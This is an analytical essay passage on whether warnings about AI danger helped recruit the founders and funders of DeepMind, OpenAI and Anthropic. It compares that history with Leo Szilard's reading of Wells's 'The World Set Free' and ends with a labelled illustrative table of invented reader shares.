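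By then Altman had written to Musk. In an email on 25 May 2015, he said he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first, and he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation. In June Altman sent a plan for a laboratory that would create the first general AI, spread its benefits widely and treat safety as a first-class requirement, and Musk agreed to all of it. The emails became public because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, accusing them of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given money. The case came to trial in 2026.

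These emails are better evidence than the 2023 post. They are private, they were written at the time, and neither man had a reason to pretend to the other that he feared AI. However, the two sides in a lawsuit do choose which emails to put forward. Altman's only step from the danger of AI to building it is the belief that nobody could stop it. He doesn't argue for that belief, and neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had shown that it was true. The emails also name a rival, which no warning about AI had done.

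Musk was at least as preoccupied with the rival. In February 2016 he wrote to his colleagues at OpenAI that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that it would be very bad news if it won. DeepMind had a safety board because its founders worried about AI. NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reported that Google had agreed to set one up when it bought the company for some $500 million. Musk had attended the board's meeting as a guest and heard DeepMind's plans, and Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed. If Mallaby's account is right, a precaution against the danger helped to inform a competitor.

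At least one warning reached OpenAI's founders just after they started the lab. Six days after the announcement, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He imagined a world that responds to the invention of the atomic bomb by sending every household instructions for building one, and is destroyed within a week. Musk and Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs controlled by many people would be safer than a single AI controlled by Google. Alexander answered that this would help if the danger was a malicious owner, but would make things worse if the real problem was that nobody knew how to control the AI.

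Somebody sent the essay to Musk on 2 January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was still right for now, if only "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup". They had understood the warning and changed their plans about publishing, as Szilard had in 1935, while continuing to build.

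### Anthropic: leaving one laboratory to start another

The founders of Anthropic were already building AI when they started the company. Dario Amodei had trained as a physicist and worked at Baidu and Google before he joined OpenAI in 2016, where he led research on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 language models. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they set up Anthropic in 2021.

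In 2023 Amodei told *Fortune* that the group had believed language models would keep improving, almost without limit, as their makers put more computing power into them. They had also believed that making the models bigger was not enough and that work on safety was needed too. In a statement of its views that year, Anthropic said it expected AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution and was not confident that it would go well. Amodei described the break in more personal terms in a 2024 podcast interview, saying it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to carry out one's own with people one trusts.

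Amodei also encountered warnings early. Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei since about 2005 and that they had talked on and off about AGI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on which Amodei was a lead author, turned some of the general worries into practical experiments. But his account of why he founded a company begins with results from his own laboratory. By 2020 he had watched GPT-3 work, and that gave him his own evidence that powerful AI was coming, whatever he had read earlier about its dangers.

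Danger is much more central to Anthropic's account of itself than to DeepMind's or OpenAI's, and it gave the founders a reason to have a separate company. They thought that a safety-minded laboratory at the front could study the most capable models and set an example for its competitors. The objection is that such a laboratory is also one more competitor. Patel raised this with Legg, saying that people who had entered the field to speed up safety might have sped up capabilities far more.

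The release of ChatGPT shows how this can happen even when a company holds back. Anthropic said it trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for research rather than release it yet. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT that November because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

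### Investors and donors

The warnings' influence is clearest among the laboratories' backers. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and became one of the main donors to research on AI risk. His fund also invested in DeepMind after its first round and ended up with about one per cent of the company. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million.

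Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, followed a similar path. In its 2010 post GiveWell did not yet have a settled view of the Singularity Institute, and it knew the subject from two blogs, Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias, and a talk with the institute's president. In 2015 Karnofsky was one of the people who read Altman's drafts. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation he ran, granted OpenAI $30 million and he received a seat on its board, an arrangement meant to influence how OpenAI handled safety. He disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

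The largest early sum came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who led a $580 million investment in Anthropic in 2022 through his cryptocurrency business, which collapsed in a fraud that year. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the greatest threats to humanity. He also expected to make money, and it is impossible to say how much each motive mattered.

We have evidence that the donors and Tallinn read about the dangers of AI before they put in money. Their reasoning was also narrower than a founder's, because they could believe that someone was going to build AGI, and prefer to have a stake in how it was built, without believing that building it was a good idea.

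### What Yudkowsky thinks of it

Yudkowsky accepts that worry about AI led to OpenAI, and regards this as a disaster. Before Altman's post, he had written on Twitter that nothing else Musk did could make up for the damage done by launching OpenAI. He thought the few people working on AGI had "a nascent spirit of cooperation" until then. In his view, Musk made the question who should own the technology, even though it would kill its owner along with everyone else.

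Yudkowsky told the story at more length on the podcast *Bankless*, in an episode that came out about two weeks after Altman's post. Musk had come to a conference on the risks of AI, apparently the one held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Yudkowsky hoped that powerful people had at last noticed the problem. The conference led to OpenAI, which he considered close to the worst possible response. In his view, its founders had heard that AI was dangerous and concluded that the wrong people might get it. He had been trying to tell them that nobody knew how to make it safe, so it made no difference who got it.

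This is a fair reading of the emails, in which Altman worries about who will be first and mentions safety as a requirement that he expects the laboratory to meet. But it doesn't show that the warnings played no role. Yudkowsky's institute had planned for the right people to build the first superhuman AI, and a reader could easily adopt that goal and drop the requirement of provable safety.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers disagree with him that the result was bad. They think advertising companies or finance would have produced AGI anyway, and that it is better for people who at least know the arguments to lead its development. If the warnings only changed who was in front, they may have done some good, but if they brought AGI several years closer, Yudkowsky is right to count them as a loss.

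### Deep learning, money and curiosity

Most of what made AGI look possible had nothing to do with Yudkowsky. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, in Toronto, entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Google bought Hinton's small company within months, Facebook opened its own AI laboratory in 2013, and both companies bid for DeepMind. Nobody has suggested that these firms acted out of fear of superintelligence. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

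DeepMind was founded two years before the ImageNet result, when Legg's forecast still counted as eccentric, so the success of deep learning cannot explain its founding. That success does explain why Google would pay about $500 million for the company in 2014, and why Altman could expect to hire good researchers a year later. Hassabis had not been keen to sell, but according to the reviewer on LessWrong, he was tired of raising money and chose Google mainly because it could promise enough computing power, although Facebook had offered more. Judging by Altman's first email, Google's purchase was the immediate cause of OpenAI's founding.

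Legg told Patel that DeepMind had probably sped up progress in AI capabilities, but perhaps only a bit. Its program AlphaGo had changed some minds by beating the world's best players of the board game Go. But ImageNet was not DeepMind's work, and in Legg's experience researchers about to publish often find that somebody else has the same idea.

Money and ambition were certainly among the founders' motives. In 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing about turning the charity into a company, Greg Brockman, its president and another of its founders, asked himself in a private diary what would take him to a billion dollars. The diary is an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk's conduct looks like rivalry as much as fear. Mallaby writes that after Hassabis rejected Musk's bid, Musk wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. Sutskever and Brockman came to fear Musk himself. In September 2017 they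 wrote to him that OpenAI existed to prevent a dictatorship based on AGI and should not have a structure that would let him become the dictator.

Curiosity is another motive. Hinton once told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." The danger he foresaw neither attracted him to the work nor deterred him from it.

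These motives are compatible. Altman's remarks in the first half of 2015 suggest that he was afraid of AI, eager to beat Google and aware of the chance to build a great company, all at the same time. Without that fear, he might still have started an AI company, since he funded new companies for a living. But it probably wouldn't have been a charity that promised to put safety first, and Musk, whose money and name it needed at the start, probably wouldn't have joined.

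### Reasons to talk about danger

Founders benefit from saying that the dangers of AI motivated them. A technology that might end the world sounds powerful, which interests investors. Researchers who worry about AI will work more willingly for founders who share their concern. A founder who says that the technology is coming anyway and that others would be less careful has an answer to why he is building it. Large companies may also find strict rules easier to meet than newcomers do.

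There is some evidence that OpenAI thought about newcomers. The programmer Simon Willison reprinted an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, another exhibit in the lawsuit. Altman recommended a step, saying it would discourage others from releasing models of similar power and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded." He might have wanted this because he feared a race or because he wanted to win one, and we can't tell which from the email.

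The date of a statement affects how well it shows a founder's motives. Legg called AI his greatest worry for the century in 2011, when most of his field thought him a crank for expecting AGI at all and voicing fear of it could only hurt his reputation. Altman's posts came three months before he proposed a laboratory to Musk, though he may already have been considering one. Statements from after 2022, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were selling products and talking to governments, are weaker evidence of what moved anyone in 2010 or 2015. Altman's post about Yudkowsky is one of these, and it also suited him because it made one of OpenAI's fiercest critics partly responsible for the company.

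### The same founders in 2026

By 2026 several of these founders were asking for restraint. In a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June, Hassabis said AI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. He feared a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories and wanted regulation that could keep up with them.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first proposal on its own, that Altman agreed and promised to match it, and that Musk, who by then had his own AI company, posted "Dario is right".

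Their motives are as hard to separate as before, so this doesn't prove that they meant it all along. Letting in evaluators requires some sacrifice from a company. Slowing down requires far more, and Amodei's proposals for doing that depend on what other companies and governments do. A company that is ahead and calls for everyone to slow down together would also keep its lead if they did.

The statements bear more directly on the premise of Altman's first email to Musk. In 2015 he proposed a new laboratory because he thought it almost certain that nobody could stop AI. Slowing AI down is less drastic than stopping it but takes the same kind of agreement, and in 2015 far fewer companies would have had to agree. DeepMind was well ahead, Google had accepted a safety board, and Musk was a guest at the board's meeting. Mallaby still leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer on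 LessWrong is not convinced, because rival states have agreed on limits for nuclear weapons.

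## How does a warning recruit inventors, and how alike are the two cases?

A warning recruits a reader if reading it leads them to work on building the technology. Someone who has taken that path usually believes four things:

- People can build the technology.
- It matters more than anything else the reader could work on.
- The reader, or somebody the reader trusts, should build it before somebody worse does.
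- The same reasons will persuade other people to give money or labour.

A person can get the four beliefs from different sources. Szilard and the founders of AI laboratories got some of them from warnings and the rest from physics, computing forecasts, friends and rivals.

### Believing that it can be done

Three years before *Superintelligence* came out, Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogued ways that spreading true information can do harm. One is the idea hazard, in which a general idea creates a risk when it spreads, even if nobody supplies the details. His example was the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance "a suitably prepared developer" needs.

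Wells's novel was a weak idea hazard because nobody in 1914 was prepared in this sense. Anyone could read about atomic bombs, and Rutherford did, but physicists learned nothing from the novel about how to make them. Szilard took it for fiction in 1932. His own idea of a neutron chain reaction was more dangerous, so he kept his patent secret. But the idea gave little guidance until fission was discovered, when several physicists thought of a chain reaction within weeks without his help.

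With AI, computer scientists had been predicting machines as clever as people since the 1950s, before Yudkowsky was born. The founders' belief that such a machine had become feasible came mostly from sources other than him. Legg got it from Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power, and Amodei from watching language models improve. It is less clear where Musk and Altman got it. Both recommended Bostrom's book, but that doesn't show when either first thought AI feasible, and Musk had invested in DeepMind before the book came out.

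Bostrom also pointed out that showing something works can give valuable information to anyone who wants to copy it. ChatGPT recruited more builders in this way than any essay did, since companies that had never taken an interest in Yudkowsky's arguments hurried to make chatbots within months of its release.

David Kirby, who studies how scientists work with film-makers, coined the term "diegetic prototype" in *The Future Is Now* (2010) for a machine that works in a film even though nobody has built a working one. The term comes from "diegesis", film scholars' word for the world inside a story. The characters treat the machine as an ordinary object, and audiences come away thinking that people need it, that it works and that it does good. In *Threshold* (1981), a surgeon gives a young woman a permanent artificial heart. Robert Jarvik, who was developing a real one, designed the film's model.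 It whirrs faintly when the surgeon switches it on, and the patient later walks out of the hospital. A little over a year after the film, doctors in Utah implanted Jarvik's heart in a living patient.

Wells's atomic cars, which do 37 miles to the penny, fit this description. A plot usually needs its machines to work, so the reader gets used to them. In 1914 the bomb partly persuaded a *Scientific American* reviewer that it existed. But Kirby thinks that even a very evocative novel lacks the pictures that make a film convincing, which may be why Wells's novel did not convince Szilard.

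Another of Bostrom's terms, "evocation hazard", fits Szilard better. Such a hazard arises when a vivid description sets off a state of mind that a dry account of the same events would not. Soddy's non-fiction carried a similar warning, but Szilard credited Wells.

### Deciding that nothing matters more

Information can also do harm when it is already in print. Someone who wants to hurt people has many possible methods and must find the few that would work best. Writers who discuss the most dangerous methods shorten that search. Bostrom called this an attention hazard.

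Szilard and the AI founders weren't looking for ways to hurt people, but ambitious people who want to do good also have to search for a project to spend their lives on. A writer who argues that one technology will save or destroy everybody does much of that searching for them. This explanation fits AI better than the idea hazard does, because people already had the idea of thinking machines. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that AI deserved more attention than anything else.

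Some of their readers also had a way of calculating how much the work mattered. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. On this view, reducing the risk of human extinction matters more than building a hospital. The numbers are large even if we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today. Lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives on average, and a founder who raises it by the same amount causes eight million deaths on average. The work looks equally important in both cases, so the calculation can't show the founder whether he is helping.

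Szilard's behaviour in the 1930s suggests that the novel didn't have this effect on him, since he considered leaving physics in 1933 and was ready to give up his patent in 1938. Only fission made Wells's predictions seem real to him. *Between science and science fiction* (Korenič Tratnik 2026) treats this as a delayed effect, in which the novel stayed in Szilard's imagination until physics made its predictions credible. That is plausible, but the article also traces his interest in atomic power and interstellar travel to his meeting with Wells in 1929, which is probably the same mix-up with Otto Mandl that Lanouette made.

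### Better me than them

Wells put a version of this argument into the novel, where Holsten publishes because somebody else would make the discovery anyway. Szilard chose secrecy instead, and in 1933 he gave no sign of racing anybody. His fear of Germany came later, so it explains why he pushed for an American project, but not why he invented the chain reaction. OpenAI, by contrast, had a rival, Google, from the start.

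Kirby's account of the film *Destination Moon* (1950) shows how a rival can turn a danger into a reason to build. The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, a former naval engineer, wrote the first script and was the main science consultant. He wanted the public to support space travel, so he cut a meteor shower that made the trip look risky. But he fought to keep a speech in which a general tells a group of industrialists that whoever first launches missiles from the Moon will control the Earth. "The race is on, and we'd better win it," the general says. One possible backer objected even to veiled references to Russia. The speech warns about rockets, but Heinlein included it to get rockets built. Danger normally counts against what Kirby calls a technology's benevolence, but here it was presented as proof that America needed the technology.

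Scott Alexander described the AI version in a 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex, using two imagined researchers. Dr Good will test his AI until he is confident that it is safe, while Dr Amoral doesn't bother. Testing takes time, so Dr Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr Good's team. After talking to people in the field, he thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation" by a Dr Good who could not both keep up and stay careful.

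But nobody thinks he is Dr Amoral. DeepMind's founders thought of themselves as the careful ones, OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind as the danger, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to do more about safety. The same thing happened again in 2024. *AGI and the Future of Civilization*, a blog post by the consultancy NOBL, describes how Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from the OpenAI team that was supposed to find ways to control superhuman AI. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within weeks he had joined Anthropic, and Sutskever had started his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

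In a 2011 paper, Bostrom gave a reason not to join a race like this, though he was writing about weapons. Suppose a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret. Each time it invents a new generation, its enemies acquire the one before. Its lead stays the same, and everybody's weapons become more destructive. A country that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible might therefore advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. He added that a country with far better conventional weapons than its enemies might be unwise to rush to invent a fission bomb. America could not rely on such a lead in 1939, because scientists in Germany had discovered fission. DeepMind came closer to having such a lead in 2015, and OpenAI's founders set out to end it.

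The case for going first also depends on believing that somebody will build the technology anyway. AlgorithmWatch complains that many leading proponents of AI treat AGI as inevitable, and quotes Altman's announcement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build it. Kirby reports that historians and sociologists of technology generally reject inevitability, because a lack of money, public indifference or disbelief can stop a technology or change its course. But one competitor will find it hard to act on this view when the others don't share it.

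By 2026 governments were using the argument as well. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of disaster by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The group had just proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Two months later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. The warning had reached the top of the government without making it willing to slow down, though nobody has shown that Bessent took his argument from *AI 2027*.

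### Persuading other people

Szilard promoted his idea in a letter to Hirst by pointing him to Wells's pages about a new source of energy. The letter got him a hearing but no money. By August he was telling the General Electric Company that he had kept to a single subject in order to make only claims that published experiments already supported. The letter he drafted for Einstein in 1939 was about uranium, bombs and Germany, and did not mention the novel.

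Kirby's examples suggest that stories are more useful for winning over backers than for inspiring inventors. The rocket scientist Hermann Oberth had only theories to show investors when he advised the director Fritz Lang on *Woman in the Moon* (1929). He agreed to launch a real rocket at the premiere, but his experiments kept exploding and he fled Berlin. The film's launch scene still thrilled the audience, and enthusiasts showed it at a fundraising event two years later.

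Frightening stories can work too. In *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a man uses virtual reality to try to take over the world's computers, which angered many people who were promoting the technology. The film took $150 million on a $10 million budget, and its director, Brett Leonard, then raised venture capital for an interactive entertainment company. Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* is also a cautionary film, according to Kirby. John Underkoffler designed the film's computer, which people control by waving their hands. He later founded a company and won a contract from Raytheon, a defence firm, to develop the device for the American military. He told Kirby he was disturbed by how fast the film's surveillance technology was becoming real.

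But Leonard was already promoting interactive technology, and Underkoffler had worked on interactive computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before he was involved with the film. The films brought them money, though much of the evidence for this is what they told Kirby, and both men had promoted themselves for a living. With AI too, the clearest evidence that warnings had an effect concerns funders, such as Jaan Tallinn.

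Some critics think talk of extinction is a sales pitch. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia mostly play down the risk, which would be strange if frightening people were good for business. It adds that Altman has sounded less worried in public as OpenAI has grown and come under pressure from investors. This is good evidence that the founders' fears were real, though the fears may also have helped them hire and raise money.

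### Who has compared the two cases

Few writers have compared Wells's novel with writing about AI, and most of them weren't asking whether warnings recruit inventors. Alexander came closest, with a story in which a warning leads its readers to build the weapon. His Slate Star Codex essay on OpenAI opens with *The World Set Free*, and he asks what would have happened if the rich and educated of the 1910s had taken it seriously. He imagines them worrying that the first country to get the bomb would become a dictator over the rest, so in 1920 they pool their money to develop it themselves, and end up sending out the instructions that destroy the world. Alexander was satirising OpenAI and doesn't mention Szilard, but he did write that several of the people behind OpenAI had read Bostrom and were deeply worried.

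Malik (2024), in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, argued that fear of a technology helps a few people take charge of it. He called this "the Egbert manoeuvre", after Wells's king, who expects the governed to consent by saying nothing. His modern example is an exchange in which Sutskever and Musk agreed that OpenAI need not share its science. Malik also thought, in March 2024, that AI was a long way from endangering humanity. His argument doesn't depend on that claim, since a few people can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one. The argument partly fits Szilard, who wanted a small circle of physicists to decide who could read their results. But he didn't try to keep the power for himself, and he asked others to decide what should happen to his patents.

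*AI's 1930s moment (2025)*, an essay in the magazine UnHerd, imagines an educated person in the early 1930s deciding whether to believe Soddy, who thought atomic energy could power or destroy cities, or Rutherford, who called such talk moonshine. Today's reader has to choose between Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who fear human extinction, and Yann LeCun, who calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". The essay argues that if experts disagree about whether a technology could destroy the world, it makes sense to be a bit scared. That is sensible advice for a layperson, but fear is a less helpful guide for people who can build the technology. The same essay recounts how a warning about Germany led to the Manhattan Project.

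Yudkowsky also uses Szilard as an example in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published in 2025 with Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI. The supplement's *Why write a book about superhuman AI as an extinction threat?* presents Szilard as the first person to realise that chain reactions were possible, and so to see one of history's turns coming. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can see another. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells the story of Fermi's "Nuts!" and Rabi's answer about ten per cent. They conclude that people can sometimes foresee a drastic change, that even a great physicist's first reaction is a poor guide to it, and that insisting on a conversation sometimes averts a disaster. They don't conclude that every remote danger deserves attention, because they don't consider ten per cent remote.

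Their history is too tidy. They write that Fermi lost the argument about publishing, but the Columbia papers came out in April 1939. They end the story with Fermi's reactor and leave out the letter to Roosevelt, so a reader would not learn that Szilard, who asked for restraint, also asked for an American project. They don't mention Wells on either page, or the possibility that a warning might attract builders, though in 2023 Altman had credited Yudkowsky with attracting them. Altman's post makes Yudkowsky sound more like Wells than like Szilard, to whom he compares himself.

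In its post, NOBL directly compares OpenAI with Szilard, saying that OpenAI saw the risks as clearly as he saw the chain reaction and that both found that seeing a danger was not enough to stop it. NOBL misses that both were trying to build the technology they saw as dangerous.

Other writers make the accusation about AI without mentioning the 1930s. A 2024 Salon article claimed that no group had done more to speed up the race to AGI than the "AI doomers", by founding companies, funding them, popularising the idea and organising conferences. Some people inside that movement agree. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes two members of LessWrong who thought their community had played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had considerably changed when AGI would arrive. One of them would have preferred a world without the three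 companies. The post's author, the economist Tyler Cowen, agreed about the influence but was much happier about it.

### How far the likeness goes

The two cases are most alike in the people involved. Szilard wanted atomic power and dreaded atomic bombs, so he looked for money to develop the power while trying to keep the possibility of bombs secret. Altman, Musk and Legg showed the same mixture of ambition and fear. In both cases the builders also tried to hold the technology back. Szilard campaigned for secrecy in 1939 and petitioned the president in July 1945 to consider the morality of using the bomb, but officials ignored him. According to Axios, AI companies were asking to be slowed down in September 2026, after years of warning about the technology while the business of building it grew.

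Szilard knew how odd requests of this kind can sound. Korenič Tratnik describes Szilard's story *The Mark Gable Foundation* (1948), in which a rich man who thinks science is moving too fast slows it down by keeping the best scientists busy with fashionable nonsense. Altman and Amodei have an advantage over Szilard because they still run the companies they founded and can stop their own work. By 1945 the army controlled the bomb, and Szilard could only write petitions.

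The two cases differ mostly in the warnings and the circumstances around them. Wells wrote a novel with a happy ending that readers could enjoy without accepting any particular claim, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote arguments, inviting readers to agree and then act. Yudkowsky also had an institute, through which DeepMind's founders met their first investor.

Money makes the two cases less alike. Szilard did his decisive experiment in 1939 with a $2,000 cheque from an acquaintance, worth perhaps $40,000 in 2021 dollars. In 2021, Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, about 3,000 times as much. A warning can do more than change what one physicist thinks about if it persuades investors who can pay for a laboratory.

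The threat was also different. Germany had just occupied Czechoslovakia when Szilard was asking physicists to keep quiet, and German scientists had told their government about uranium before he told the American government. In 2015 the rival was Google, which had agreed to set up a safety board. Szilard could also reasonably think that the bomb would be safe in some hands, so that keeping it out of the wrong ones would help. That reasoning does not help someone who thinks that superhuman AI would kill everybody, whoever built it.

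AI is the clearer case of recruitment. Its warnings reached the founders before they founded anything, gave some of them their reasons for doing so, and brought in some of the funding. Szilard had read a warning, but he got his idea from physics, and the warning mainly affected how he handled that idea.

Warnings may have had that second effect on the AI founders too. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues that people who blame Yudkowsky for speeding up AI forget that the founders' worries also made safety part of the work from the beginning. It imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, nobody takes AGI seriously, and the public discovers language models in 2025, more than two years later than it really did. The essay cautions against reasoning from made-up evidence, but it raises a fair question about whether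 a later start would have been safer if nobody at the laboratories had been worried.

### Readers who turned away

Everyone in this story built something or funded it. A student who read Yudkowsky in 2010 and decided against a career in AI would have founded no company and left no emails for a court to publish. Even if warnings turned away a hundred such people for each founder they recruited, the surviving documents would look much the same.

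So it isn't enough to know that many founders had read the warnings. Suppose that eight in ten had. How much this matters depends on how many of the other people who could have started an AI laboratory had read them as well. Treating founders as a small part of that group, one can estimate how much likelier readers were than non-readers to become founders:

ratio = (founders who read ÷ founders who did not) × (others who did not read ÷ others who read)

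The shares in this table are invented, to show how much the answer changes.

| Founders who had read the warnings | Others who had read them | Readers' chance of founding a laboratory, relative to non-readers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 16 times as high |
| 80% | 40% | 6 times as high |
| 80% | 80% | the same |
| 80% | 90% | less than half as high |

In the last row, people who read the warnings are less likely than non-readers to become founders, even though most founders had read them. Nobody seems to have counted the readers among the people who could have founded a laboratory and didn't. Even a high ratio would not show that the warnings recruited founders, because people who already want to build AGI look for things to read about it.

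Concern for reputation may also have skewed who stayed in AGI research. Bostrom noted that serious academics avoid subjects that attract cranks, for fear of being taken for one. DeepMind's first safety researcher had that worry and would only work on safety part-time. If cautious people avoided AGI for this reason before 2012, the field would have been left with a larger share of bold people, regardless of the warnings.

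A few people who turned away left a record. The best documented is Yudkowsky, whose own arguments turned him against building a superhuman mind. Soddy did little research on radioactivity after the First World War and wrote about economics instead, apparently in part because he thought the economic system turned science towards destruction. But he had feared atomic weapons before Wells wrote about them. In 1943 Lise Meitner was famous enough to be invited to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos, so we have a record of her refusal.

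Wells's other readers are even harder to count. Three physicists are known to have read the novel before 1933. Soddy warned of the dangers of atomic energy, Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing it, and Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Three readers are too few to calculate anything from, and nobody asked other physicists whether they had read the novel.
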